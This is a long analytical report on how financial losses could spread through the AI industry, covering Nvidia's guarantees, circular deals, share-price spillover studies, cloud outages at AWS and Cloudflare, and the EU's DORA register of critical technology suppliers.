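EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees total at most $118 billion, of which about $13 billion is outside the Ohio project. In July, the maximum for its guarantees of cloud partners' leases was $3.5 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research. If the $13 billion and the $3.5 billion cover the same kind of guarantee, Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio grew almost fourfold in three months.

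Nvidia could probably absorb the loss. The Ohio ceiling equals 46% of its shareholders' equity in July, the kind of ratio DebtRank uses to calculate how losses spread, but it is less than the $118 billion profit Nvidia made in the preceding six months. However, Nvidia earns those profits by selling to the same industry, so if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay out while its income was falling.

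Nvidia announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining existing investors SoftBank and OpenAI. Nvidia also helps to support SB Energy's debts, and OpenAI rents from it. SoftBank reported a $7 billion quarterly loss in November, and Francis attributes the largest part to power equipment ordered for AI data centres.

### Signed commitments and announced plans

Purchase commitments can be much larger than investments. Anthropic's amended filing for its planned initial public offering lists $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power, according to Francis. About half is due before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors cover the difference.

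A purchase commitment binds the buyer, but the supplier collects only if the buyer can pay. Cloud companies may build data centres and borrow against such a contract long before most of the money arrives. If Anthropic were the buyer and could not pay, a cloud company that also owns Anthropic shares, as Amazon does, would lose on both the contract and the shares.

Nvidia also has commitments to its suppliers, and would still have to pay them if customers cancelled orders. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's November filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's margin implies that it spent about $29 billion that quarter on producing what it sold. If the commitments are all for parts and manufacturing, they would cover more than three years of production at that rate, or less if sales keep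 growing.

Other large figures include amounts that are not yet under contract. Nvidia puts OpenAI's purchases of its systems through 2030 at roughly $600 billion, but this includes both existing and planned commitments, and part of it depends on whether Nvidia chooses to extend the Ohio project. In its July-quarter results, Nvidia announced partnerships with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors "over time, subject to definitive agreements".

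| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's shares and other securities without a public market | $93.9 billion | Held on 26 July 2026 |
| Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus | up to $105 billion | Signed, takes effect in 2028–2030 |
| Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers | $390 billion | Disclosed in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $895 billion | Disclosed in its share-sale filing, about half due by the end of 2030 |
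| OpenAI's purchases of Nvidia systems through 2030 | about $600 billion | Partly planned, partly dependent on an option |
| Outside financing for Nvidia-based data centres | over $500 billion | Awaiting final agreements |

The amount announced for a deal can shrink before any money moves. By November, OpenAI had taken in $11 billion from a funding round first sized at $30 billion. Francis labels each deal as completed, signed, a letter of intent or paused, a simple and useful practice that a supervisor could copy. His map is less useful for estimating how common circular deals are because, as he acknowledges, he chose the deals for being circular.

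Even signed amounts should not be added together, because the same money can be counted more than once. When a developer commits 10 to a cloud company, the cloud company may order chips for 6, and the chip designer may then commit 2 to its manufacturer. These commitments add up to 18, but the developer's 10 has to fund them all. The total would also be a poor guide to the loss if the developer failed, because each firm would lose a different amount.

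### A loop of three firms

A firm can depend on a company that it sells nothing to. In an invented example, a chip firm sells chips worth 10 units of money a year to a cloud company, which uses them to serve a developer. The chip firm also owns shares in the developer worth 5 units and guarantees 8 units of the developer's lease on an office and data centre owned by an outside landlord.

If the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the landlord calls on the guarantee, so the chip firm loses up to 13 on its balance sheet. The cloud provider then has no customer for the new chips and may stop buying them, so the chip firm could also lose up to 10 a year in sales. At a gross margin of 75%, losing 10 of sales reduces profit by 7.5, or by up to 10 if the chip firm has already committed to buy the parts and can't use them elsewhere.

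Now apply the BIS definition to each pair of firms.

| Pair | Investment | Sales | Circular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firm and cloud | none | 10 | No |
| Cloud and developer | none | computing power | No |
| Chip firm and developer | 5 | none | No |

No pair of firms has both an investment and a sale, so the circular share of investment is 0%. If the developer bought the same chips directly from the chip firm, instead of another company buying them, the share would be 100%, but the chip firm would lose just as much if the developer failed.

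The guarantee is the chip firm's largest exposure on its balance sheet, but it is missing from the table because it is neither an investment nor a sale. DebtRank would also handle it poorly, because the method passes losses along existing loans and a guarantee becomes a debt only if it is triggered. Lost sales are not a claim on anyone, so they do not appear in a network of debts.

The Ohio project has a similar structure. Nvidia guarantees obligations connected with SB Energy's campus, SB Energy leases the campus to OpenAI, and OpenAI will fill it with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia and OpenAI might well count as a circular pair in the BIS data because of other deals, but the guarantee would not add to the value of that relationship. Nvidia's stake in SB Energy would not count as circular either if SB Energy buys no chips itself.

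A computer could quickly find such loops among 972 relationships by checking, for each investment, whether any third firm buys from the investor and sells to the target. But the number of loops would soon stop being informative. Nvidia sells to all the big cloud companies, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from those companies, so nearly every stake Nvidia takes in a frontier developer would complete a loop. Reach has the same weakness in a network with a few large hubs.

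A table showing how much each firm would lose if a particular other firm failed would be more useful than sector totals. It would include shares, unpaid bills, guarantees and sales made through intermediaries. Indirect sales are hard to estimate. For example, when a chip firm sells to a cloud provider, an analyst has to know how much of the provider's chip buying depends on one AI developer, and the chip firm may not know this.

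The loss also depends on whether anyone else wants the developer's space and computing power. Nvidia argues that it could find another tenant for the Ohio site because so many companies use its systems. Suppose new tenants and customers in the invented loop replace three-quarters of the developer's demand if only the developer fails, but none if demand for AI collapses everywhere.

| Chip firm's loss | Developer fails alone | Demand collapses |
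|---|---|---|
| Shares | 5 | 5 |
| Guarantee | 2 | 8 |
| Total on the balance sheet | 7 | 13 |
| Annual sales lost through this cloud | 2.5 | 10 |

Nvidia's argument is reasonable in the first case but weak in the second. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 calls this pattern "wrong-way risk". Francis quotes its explanation that investments in such firms lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". A common shock and contagion then occur together and worsen each other. An analyst who tested only the failure of one developer at a time would miss this and judge the chip firm much safer than it is.

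### How losses could reach lenders

Losses at a chip maker become a systemic financial problem only if they damage lenders or the wider supply of credit. In January, *Financing the AI boom* predicted that private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) would provide a rapidly growing share of funding for AI. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that a rising share of AI investment was financed with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

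In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a technology firm rents it. The debt belongs to the separate company, so it may not appear among the technology firm's borrowings, even though that firm's rent repays it. In March, economists at the BIS traced how a shock could spread through such arrangements. Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the debt, and banks give the separate companies credit lines. Trouble could start when a company has to refinance, when private lenders withdraw, or when somebody calls on a guarantee.

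The BIS warned in its June annual report that the terms of circular deals are usually poorly disclosed and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*. If chips worth 10 secure two separate loans of 8, each lender believes its loan is safe, but together they can recover at most 10 of the 16. Neither lender can discover this from its own records, so someone has to compare the two loans.

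The same annual report said a sudden loss of funding could turn a disappointing return on AI into a long investment slump, according to The Next Web. It also warned that a fall in US share prices could spread wealth losses abroad, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). The first warning, about credit, matters more for systemic risk.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has raised the concern with the banks it supervises. Nikolas Speer, a senior BaFin official, described ties between AI companies "which are hard to see into from the outside", according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*. He referred to both vertical ties, such as those between suppliers and customers, and horizontal ones.

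So far, these official assessments mostly identify ways that losses could spread and offer less evidence that losses are spreading. The Bank of England found in November that spillovers between markets had been limited. Some borrowers show signs of strain. Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, recently paid interest of up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion, according to Francis. The high rate shows that lenders see a risk in Oracle, but not whether they are worried about OpenAI, Oracle's other debts or AI in general.

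An existing rule for European banks could help find these dependencies. When banks calculate large exposures, they have to treat two clients as one if financial trouble at the first would probably make it hard for the second to repay. A bank that lends to both a data centre's owner and the AI developer that rents it may therefore have to add the two loans together. To apply the rule, the bank has to know who the tenant is and how easily the owner could replace it. Private credit funds, which provide a growing share of the money, do not have to make this calculation.

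## What the share prices of AI companies can show

A private loan or guarantee may take months to appear in a filing, if it ever does, but share prices change every trading day. Most large chip and cloud companies are publicly traded, so an analyst could apply the method of the 2018 US finance study to them using public data. Economists have already estimated similar networks for big technology companies, but few of the results are sound evidence about the AI supply chain.

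### Spillovers among technology shares

*Dynamics of asymmetric connectedness among magnificent seven technology giants* (Umar, Hadad and colleagues, 2025) measures spillovers of returns and volatility among Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. It uses a version of the Diebold–Yılmaz approach that separates ordinary days from extreme gains and losses. The seven companies were closely connected. The biggest mostly transmitted shocks and the smaller ones mostly received them, although firms switched roles as market conditions changed.

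In *Dynamic Volatility Spillovers Among Major US Technology Companies*, Riyath and Aasik (2025) added IBM and Intel to the same seven companies and used daily data from April 2014 to May 2024, with coefficients that change over time. Microsoft and Google were the main transmitters, and IBM and Intel were the main receivers. Riyath and Aasik concluded that a company's place in the technology ecosystem matters more than its size, because Tesla is large but still mostly receives. The two studies disagree about what makes a company a transmitter, but both samples are so small that one company that doesn't fit the pattern can change the conclusion.

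Nvidia's role varied in Riyath and Aasik's estimates, although Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all buy its chips. This may be because the estimates mostly cover a period when AI chips were a much smaller business. Only 18 of the 122 months come after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Some of the measured spillovers probably come from nervousness about the whole market, not from the companies themselves. *Examining the volatility spillover between the fear index and the magnificent seven* found that volatility passed from the VIX to the seven companies' shares between June 2012 and March 2024.

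*Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (Lacava, 2026) is the most convincing of these studies. Its model estimates each share's value at risk, a loss that the share should exceed on only a small fraction of days, and adds a term for recent risk at other companies. For 29 Dow Jones companies between March 2008 and November 2025, the added term makes up at least 20% of the estimated risk and improves the model's forecasts on data not used to fit it. But the sample omits Nvidia and Alphabet, and the companies that help to predict Intel's worst days are mainly industrial and financial. Investors can use that information, but it would not help a supervisor identify Intel's suppliers.

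The network also depends on the data used to build it. In *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) linked US technology companies by the tone of news and social media instead of by prices. The news network became much denser around the end of 2021, but the social media network did not.

None of these samples includes TSMC, SK hynix or a company that mainly develops AI models. They may help investors diversify a portfolio of technology shares, but they are poor evidence of who depends on whom in AI.

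### The market fall of 27 January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best US models and that the company said had cost far less to train. A week later AI shares fell sharply. The episode is a useful natural experiment because no supplier had failed, and investors were reacting to news about how much computing power AI would need. In Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025), the fund manager Vey-Sern Ling warned that cheaper models could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain".

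*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's reaction that day with its reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released in July 2026.

| Company or index | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
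| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |

The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 erased roughly $590 billion of market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). In Europe, ASML closed 7% lower, while the smaller equipment makers BE Semiconductor and ASM International lost 11% and 12%, according to Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*. The losses spread to electricity companies, which investors had expected to profit from data centres. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances* reported that shares in the power company Vistra were down more than 25% during the day. Yet most US shares rose, and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%, according to the Milwaukee Independent.

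The losses partly followed the supply chain, because they were worst at companies that sell to data centres and much smaller at those that build them. But they did not follow particular contracts. Amazon, a large customer of Nvidia, barely moved, while Vistra, which makes no computer parts, fell as hard as any chip maker. The size of a fall also did not show how hard a company would be to replace. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, fell less than the two smaller equipment makers. A shared change in expectations about AI spending explains this pattern better than losses passing from firm to firm.

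The gains suggest the same conclusion. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that shares in US firms with high exposure to generative AI returned 1.2% more around the release than shares in firms with low exposure, after adjusting for normal returns. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of finance, which fits with investors expecting AI to become cheaper to adopt.

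The usual methods would handle such a day badly. A regression on monthly returns would show no direct links from it, because everything happened within one month. A variance decomposition on daily data would show a jump in connectedness, as it would after any common shock. Billio and colleagues' correction, which removes movements shared with the S&P 500, would hardly help. The index fell by only 1.5%, so even if Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the index, 14 points of its 17% fall would remain.

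Investors' fears have so far proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later, according to Taboga. A supervisor who had treated the price fall as a measure of coming losses would have raised a false alarm.

In July 2026 the two US indices fell by almost the same amount as before, but the worst losses were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese developers that compete with Moonshot. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so it threatened rival developers more than chip makers. The two events would have looked alike in the index totals, but individual share prices were enough to distinguish them without a network. A network estimated from these prices could also have linked firms that are only rivals. Taboga warns that companies were publishing results during both periods, and that July also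 brought a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The price changes are therefore not estimates of each model's effect.

### Forecasts that use supply links

If share prices are a poor guide to supply links, recorded links may predict returns better. *CrossAlpha* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of linking US companies to Japanese ones. It ranked Japanese shares each month by the recent returns of the linked US companies, and checked whether the ranking predicted the next month's returns. The score is the average monthly correlation between the ranking and those returns, divided by how much that correlation varies, and then annualised.

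Links based on similar business descriptions in annual reports scored 0.39. On this test, matching companies by official industry code scored 0.18, better than the 0.11 for a network inferred from correlated returns. But over the 11 years of data, a score of 0.39 implies a t-statistic of only about 1.3, below the usual threshold of 2. The business-description method also used annual reports from the 2024 financial year to link companies as far back as 2015.

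*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) offers a more direct test by forecasting companies' accounts instead of their share prices. Its network, built from a commercial database, contains 15,186 companies and 27,926 supplier-customer links, as well as ownership ties and links to each company's home country. The model forecasts revenue, inventory and profitability for 116 semiconductor firms, one and two quarters ahead.

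The model combines each firm's accounts with news events, disasters and trade flows by country. It then passes this information along the links, with separate weights for suppliers, customers and owners. Information from a supplier's supplier arrives one quarter later than information from a direct supplier. Hur and Samtani trained the model on 48 quarters from 2010, used the next six to tune it, and tested it on the six from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

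| Model | Revenue error, one quarter ahead | Revenue error, two quarters ahead | Profitability error, one quarter ahead | Profitability error, two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without a network | $227.5m | $313.1m | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| Same model plus a simple network | $246.2m | $295.2m | 0.066 | 0.084 |
| Full model | $173.8m | $282.1m | 0.047 | 0.069 |

The full model reduced the revenue error by 24% one quarter ahead and by 10% two quarters ahead, compared with the best model without a network. For profitability, the reduction grew from 13% to 18%, as one would expect if problems take time to spread between companies. The simple network, which treats suppliers and customers alike, made the one-quarter forecasts worse, so at that horizon data on trading links helped only when the model also distinguished between kinds of link.

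The gain may not come entirely from the links. Hur and Samtani do not report results for the full model with the links removed, and each figure comes from a single run without a significance test. The revenue error is an average in dollars, so the largest companies dominate it. An average reduction of $53.7 million across 116 firms totals $6.2 billion, which could come from better forecasts for one or two of the largest. The test covers six quarters of booming demand for AI chips, and Hur and Samtani have yet to test the model on an actual supplier disruption.

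### When the company behind the orders has no share price

A price network can contain only companies with prices. Suppose an unlisted AI developer buys chips from firm X and rents computers from cloud company Y, which uses another designer's chips. X and Y do no business with each other. News about the developer's growth moves X's shares in the same month and Y's shares a month later, perhaps because Y reports its orders later. If z_t is the news in month t, the two returns are

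X_t = z_t + e_t and Y_t = z_(t−1) + f_t,

where e_t and f_t are unrelated noise. Give z, e and f a variance of 1 each. A regression of Y's return on X's return one month earlier then has a coefficient of

Cov(Y_t, X_(t−1)) / Var(X_(t−1)) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

With 36 months of data, the t-statistic would typically be about 3.3, so the network would include an arrow from the chip firm to the cloud company. A supervisor would worry that trouble at the chip firm could spread to the cloud company, when both actually depend on a developer missing from the network.

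If the developer listed its shares and its return were exactly z_t, X's coefficient would fall to zero in a regression with all three firms. If the developer's share price were as noisy as X's, the coefficient would fall only to 0.33. The methods that Billio and colleagues and the 2018 study used would still produce the false arrow in either case, because they test two firms at a time.

OpenAI is the most important company missing from share-price data. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, outsiders can see its valuation only when it raises money. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it had lowered the target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic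 traded on cryptocurrency exchanges in July, but Taboga warns that thin trading may make their prices less informative.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Prices this unstable are noisy. The 2018 study required at least 36 monthly prices for each firm. Under that rule, Anthropic could not be included in the network until late 2029, or OpenAI until 2030. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, but its price also reflects rockets and satellites. Google DeepMind has no share price apart from Alphabet's.

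Differences in trading hours can also create false arrows. News that breaks during US trading on Monday can move Nvidia's share price that day, but it cannot move SK hynix's until Seoul opens on Tuesday. A regression on daily returns would then show Nvidia's returns predicting SK hynix's, even if both were responding to the same news. Using weekly returns reduces the problem but leaves fewer observations.

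### Diversified companies and a short history

The share prices of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft reflect advertising, shopping and office software as well as AI. Suppose one developer accounts for 10% of a cloud company's value, and the cloud company's shares typically move by 8% in a month. If the developer fails and that 10% is lost, the fall will look like an ordinary bad month, the kind that happens about once every ten months. A setback that halves the developer's value would be even harder to detect.

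Opposite effects can also cancel out in a share price. Cheaper AI could save Amazon money on chips, reduce what it can charge for renting them out, and hurt its investment in Anthropic. Its 0.2% gain in January 2025 therefore does not show that it had little at stake.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi have large AI laboratories, but in July 2026 their shares moved by −0.7%, −1.3% and +3.9%, while Zhipu AI lost more than a third of its value. Taboga attributes the difference to the three companies' other businesses. A small fall in a diversified company's shares may show that the company can absorb a loss, but not how well the developers that rent its computers could manage without it.

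The AI boom is also too short for much of this work. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, which gives 48 monthly returns, while the 2018 study covered more than 20 years. Rolling windows of 36 months would give only 13 estimates, and the first and last would share 24 months of data. Daily returns provide about a thousand observations, but they all come from the same boom. Billio and colleagues could compare their ranking of firms with the losses of 2007–2008. AI stocks have had bad days but no completed bust, so nobody can yet check whether the companies with the most inferred links would lose the most.

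### What prices still offer

Prices are still the fastest source. Investors took a week to react to R1, but the losses at equipment makers and power companies were then visible within hours. Quarterly accounts would have taken months to show a fall in orders. Prices can also reveal exposures that a supply map omits. A map that starts with AI developers could easily leave out an electricity company such as Vistra.

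Share prices also show what investors believe about future losses, and those beliefs have consequences even when they are wrong. A developer that spends more than it earns has to raise money, and it can run short because investors expect losses.

For these purposes a supervisor does not need to map directed links between firms. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how strongly each US share responds to weekly changes in AI use. The most responsive shares outperformed the least responsive around 29 releases of leading models, which suggests that a single AI-related factor moves many companies' shares at once. A supervisor could use similar estimates, or simply record which shares fall together when expectations about AI change. Such a record would have grouped Nvidia with Vistra in January 2025, and Zhipu AI with MiniMax in July 2026. The companies in each group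 are exposed to some common shock, and the supervisor could then ask them to disclose the contracts and debts that share prices do not show.

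## Cloud outages and regulators' registers of technology suppliers

An outage gives direct evidence of which companies depend on which others, whereas share prices reflect what investors fear. When one service stops, others stop with it, even if the companies have no loans or shareholdings between them. Financial regulators have begun to record this kind of dependence because banks rent computing from the same cloud companies as AI developers do.

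### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Northern Virginia began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's services use. Other programs look up DynamoDB's address in a directory that Amazon's software updates automatically.

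One program writes plans for the directory, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply them. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was still applying an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and started deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted. The directory now had no address for DynamoDB, and the software could not repair it. Amazon ran three copies so that the system could keep working if one failed, but this fault needed at least two copies working at once. Counting the backups would therefore have overstated the system's safety.

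Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the way through the outage. Most of the remaining outage was due to problems that the loss of the addresses had caused.

| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm – 2:40 am | DynamoDB | The directory had no address for it |
| 2:25 am – 10:36 am | Starting new virtual servers | The system that manages the physical machines had lost contact with them, then became overloaded while trying to restore it |
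| 5:30 am – 2:09 pm | Some of the systems that share traffic among servers | New servers failed health checks because their network settings had not arrived, and healthy capacity went out of service |

At its peak, the outage affected more than 75 AWS services, according to Converge Digest, and heise online's *AWS Outage* mentions that it also affected owners of internet-connected mattresses. Virtual servers already running kept working throughout, so a customer with enough of them and no need for DynamoDB might have noticed little, while a customer that needed to start more could not. A map of firms would show both customers with the same link to Amazon.

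Some of the dependencies surprised Amazon. Redshift, a data analysis service, runs in many regions, but a defect made it check one common type of login with a system in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in all of those regions could not run queries with that type of login. A company that had chosen a European region to avoid depending on Virginia depended on it anyway, and no contract would have recorded the dependency. Amazon's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account data then returned incorrect data, which locked out legitimate customers. Amazon had prepared for that system to fail, but not for it to return incorrect data.

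All these failures began inside Amazon, so a network with one point per firm would show them as a single point. Its links could show which firms are Amazon's customers, but not how long each would be without service. Outsiders know the details only because Amazon published them. AWS promises a public account only for failures with broad and significant effects on customers, so it may never publish one for smaller outages, which might reveal other dependencies.

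### Cloudflare, November 2025

A month later Cloudflare failed. Many websites send their traffic through its network for speed and protection against attacks. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X among the many services affected. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors that have made different choices about chips, but both depended on Cloudflare. The market shares discussed earlier, from lithography machines to models, would not have revealed this shared dependence, because Cloudflare is not in any of the layers they cover.

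According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage began with a routine change to database permissions. One of the company's products uses a list of traits from this database to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The change introduced duplicates into the list, which grew past a limit in the software that routes traffic and caused that software to crash. Serious failures began at about 11:20 UTC on 18 November, most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

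Customers on an older version of the software kept receiving traffic without error messages, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites set to block bots turned away real people. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had stopped loading. Some of those who wanted to route around Cloudflare would therefore have been unable to change their settings. Being able to replace Cloudflare within weeks would not help a website during an outage of a few hours.

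Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Their system was producing a new list every five minutes, and some lists were good while others were bad. The company's status page then went down too, by coincidence. Another company hosts that page, and it doesn't depend on Cloudflare's systems, so some of the team concluded that somebody was attacking both.

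### Outages that coincide

Inferring links from failures that happen at about the same time can also mislead on a larger scale. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. A method that links any two organisations that fail in the same week would have linked all five, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected.

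Clusters like this are more likely than they seem. Suppose that 100 large organisations each have one widely reported outage every two years, at random. That averages just under one outage a week. Four or more would fall in the same week slightly less than once a year, and five or more about once every six years. Clusters will be more common still if outages are more frequent, or if observers count any seven-day period instead of calendar weeks.

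Organisations can also fail from a common cause without affecting one another. The Associated Press noted that many were hurrying to fix software flaws that AI had found, and that rushed fixes can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a fix. If other outages had the same cause, the cluster would be a common shock rather than contagion, and a map of suppliers would not have predicted it. The timing of failures cannot distinguish the two. Amazon's and Cloudflare's accounts are better evidence because they describe how the fault spread from one system to the next.

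### The EU's registers of technology contracts

The European Union has the nearest thing to a permanent record of such links. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to keep registers of their contracts for technology services, with details of important subcontractors. The registers list the suppliers these companies need to operate, unlike banks' exposure reports, which list the clients that owe them money.

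The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the data, assessed the suppliers with national regulators, and gave those they considered critical a chance to respond. Supervisors of separate sectors rarely work from one set of links, as these three do here.

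According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the authorities consider four criteria: how much damage a large failure of the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, how heavily each financial sector relies on it, and how easily customers could replace it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into measurements. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*, the authorities calculate the share of financial firms that use the supplier for critical or important functions, and the share of total assets those firms hold. Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 3* adds a count of the systemically important banks the supplier serves.

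The first of these measurements counts links, and the second weights each link by the size of the customer, so they can give different rankings. Suppose there are five banks, four with assets of 10 and one with assets of 60. Supplier X serves the four small banks, supplier Y serves the large one, and both X and Y run their systems on cloud Z.

| Supplier | Share of banks | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
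| X | 80% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 60% |
| Z, direct contracts only | 0% | 0% |
| Z, including subcontracts | 100% | 100% |

X ranks first by number of banks and Y by assets, but only Z's failure would affect all five banks. The authorities can identify Z only if they also trace the suppliers' own suppliers. DORA requires them to count reliance through subcontractors, but the count's accuracy depends on whether each bank knows its suppliers' suppliers and records them correctly. A bank that uses an AI model through another company's software may not think of the model's developer as its supplier.

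### Who is on the list

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, the day Cloudflare failed. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies:

- **Cloud and business software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **Consulting and managed services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
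- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk

Cloudflare is not on the list. A-Team Insight found the contrast between the list and recent disruptions at unlisted companies more telling than the list itself. Morgan Lewis suggests that supervisors may be able to monitor unlisted companies indirectly, by examining how designated companies manage their subcontractors. That would work for a company that supplies Amazon or Microsoft, but not for one that sells directly to banks or to an AI developer that is also unlisted.

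The list covers the middle of the AI supply chain. It includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle but not Meta. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. The list also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be designated under DORA. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps to direct DORA oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A document from the Council of the EU refers to applications from suppliers that want to be designated, so AI companies need not wait for the authorities to act.

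Chip makers are harder for the registers to cover. Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* gives the legal definition of a technology service, which covers ongoing digital services, including rented hardware and hardware that comes with technical support through software updates. A bank that buys its own AI servers might therefore have a registered link to their maker. But Nvidia sells most of its chips to cloud companies, and TSMC manufactures for Nvidia, so a register would have to cover several steps of the supply chain to reach them. Even then, banks might notice nothing for months if TSMC stopped production, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. The registers therefore cover least thoroughly the layers where market shares are highest. This is reasonable for protecting bank services, but it makes the registers a poor guide to the AI industry's bottlenecks.

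### What supervisors can do with it

The supervisors can ask a designated supplier for information, inspect it and recommend changes. If it refuses to comply, they can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their contracts with it. This last power is weakest against the most critical suppliers, which are critical partly because their customers have no good alternative.

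Many of the companies are American, which limits the supervisors further. Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that control over cloud providers could be limited even where the list names their European subsidiaries. The October 2025 outage illustrates the difficulty, because a defect in Virginia affected Redshift customers in Europe. In January 2026, the European authorities agreed to cooperate with the Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators on overseeing critical suppliers.

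The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes a third of technology failures at financial firms to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The AI industry lacks a record of real failures against which to test a map of links, and such reports could eventually provide one. The other two-thirds of the failures would not have appeared on a map of suppliers.

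In September 2026 the European Banking Authority also issued guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). In November the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare to switch between suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Preparing to switch regions is sound advice, but switching would not have helped with the Redshift defect.

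### The United Kingdom and the Financial Stability Board

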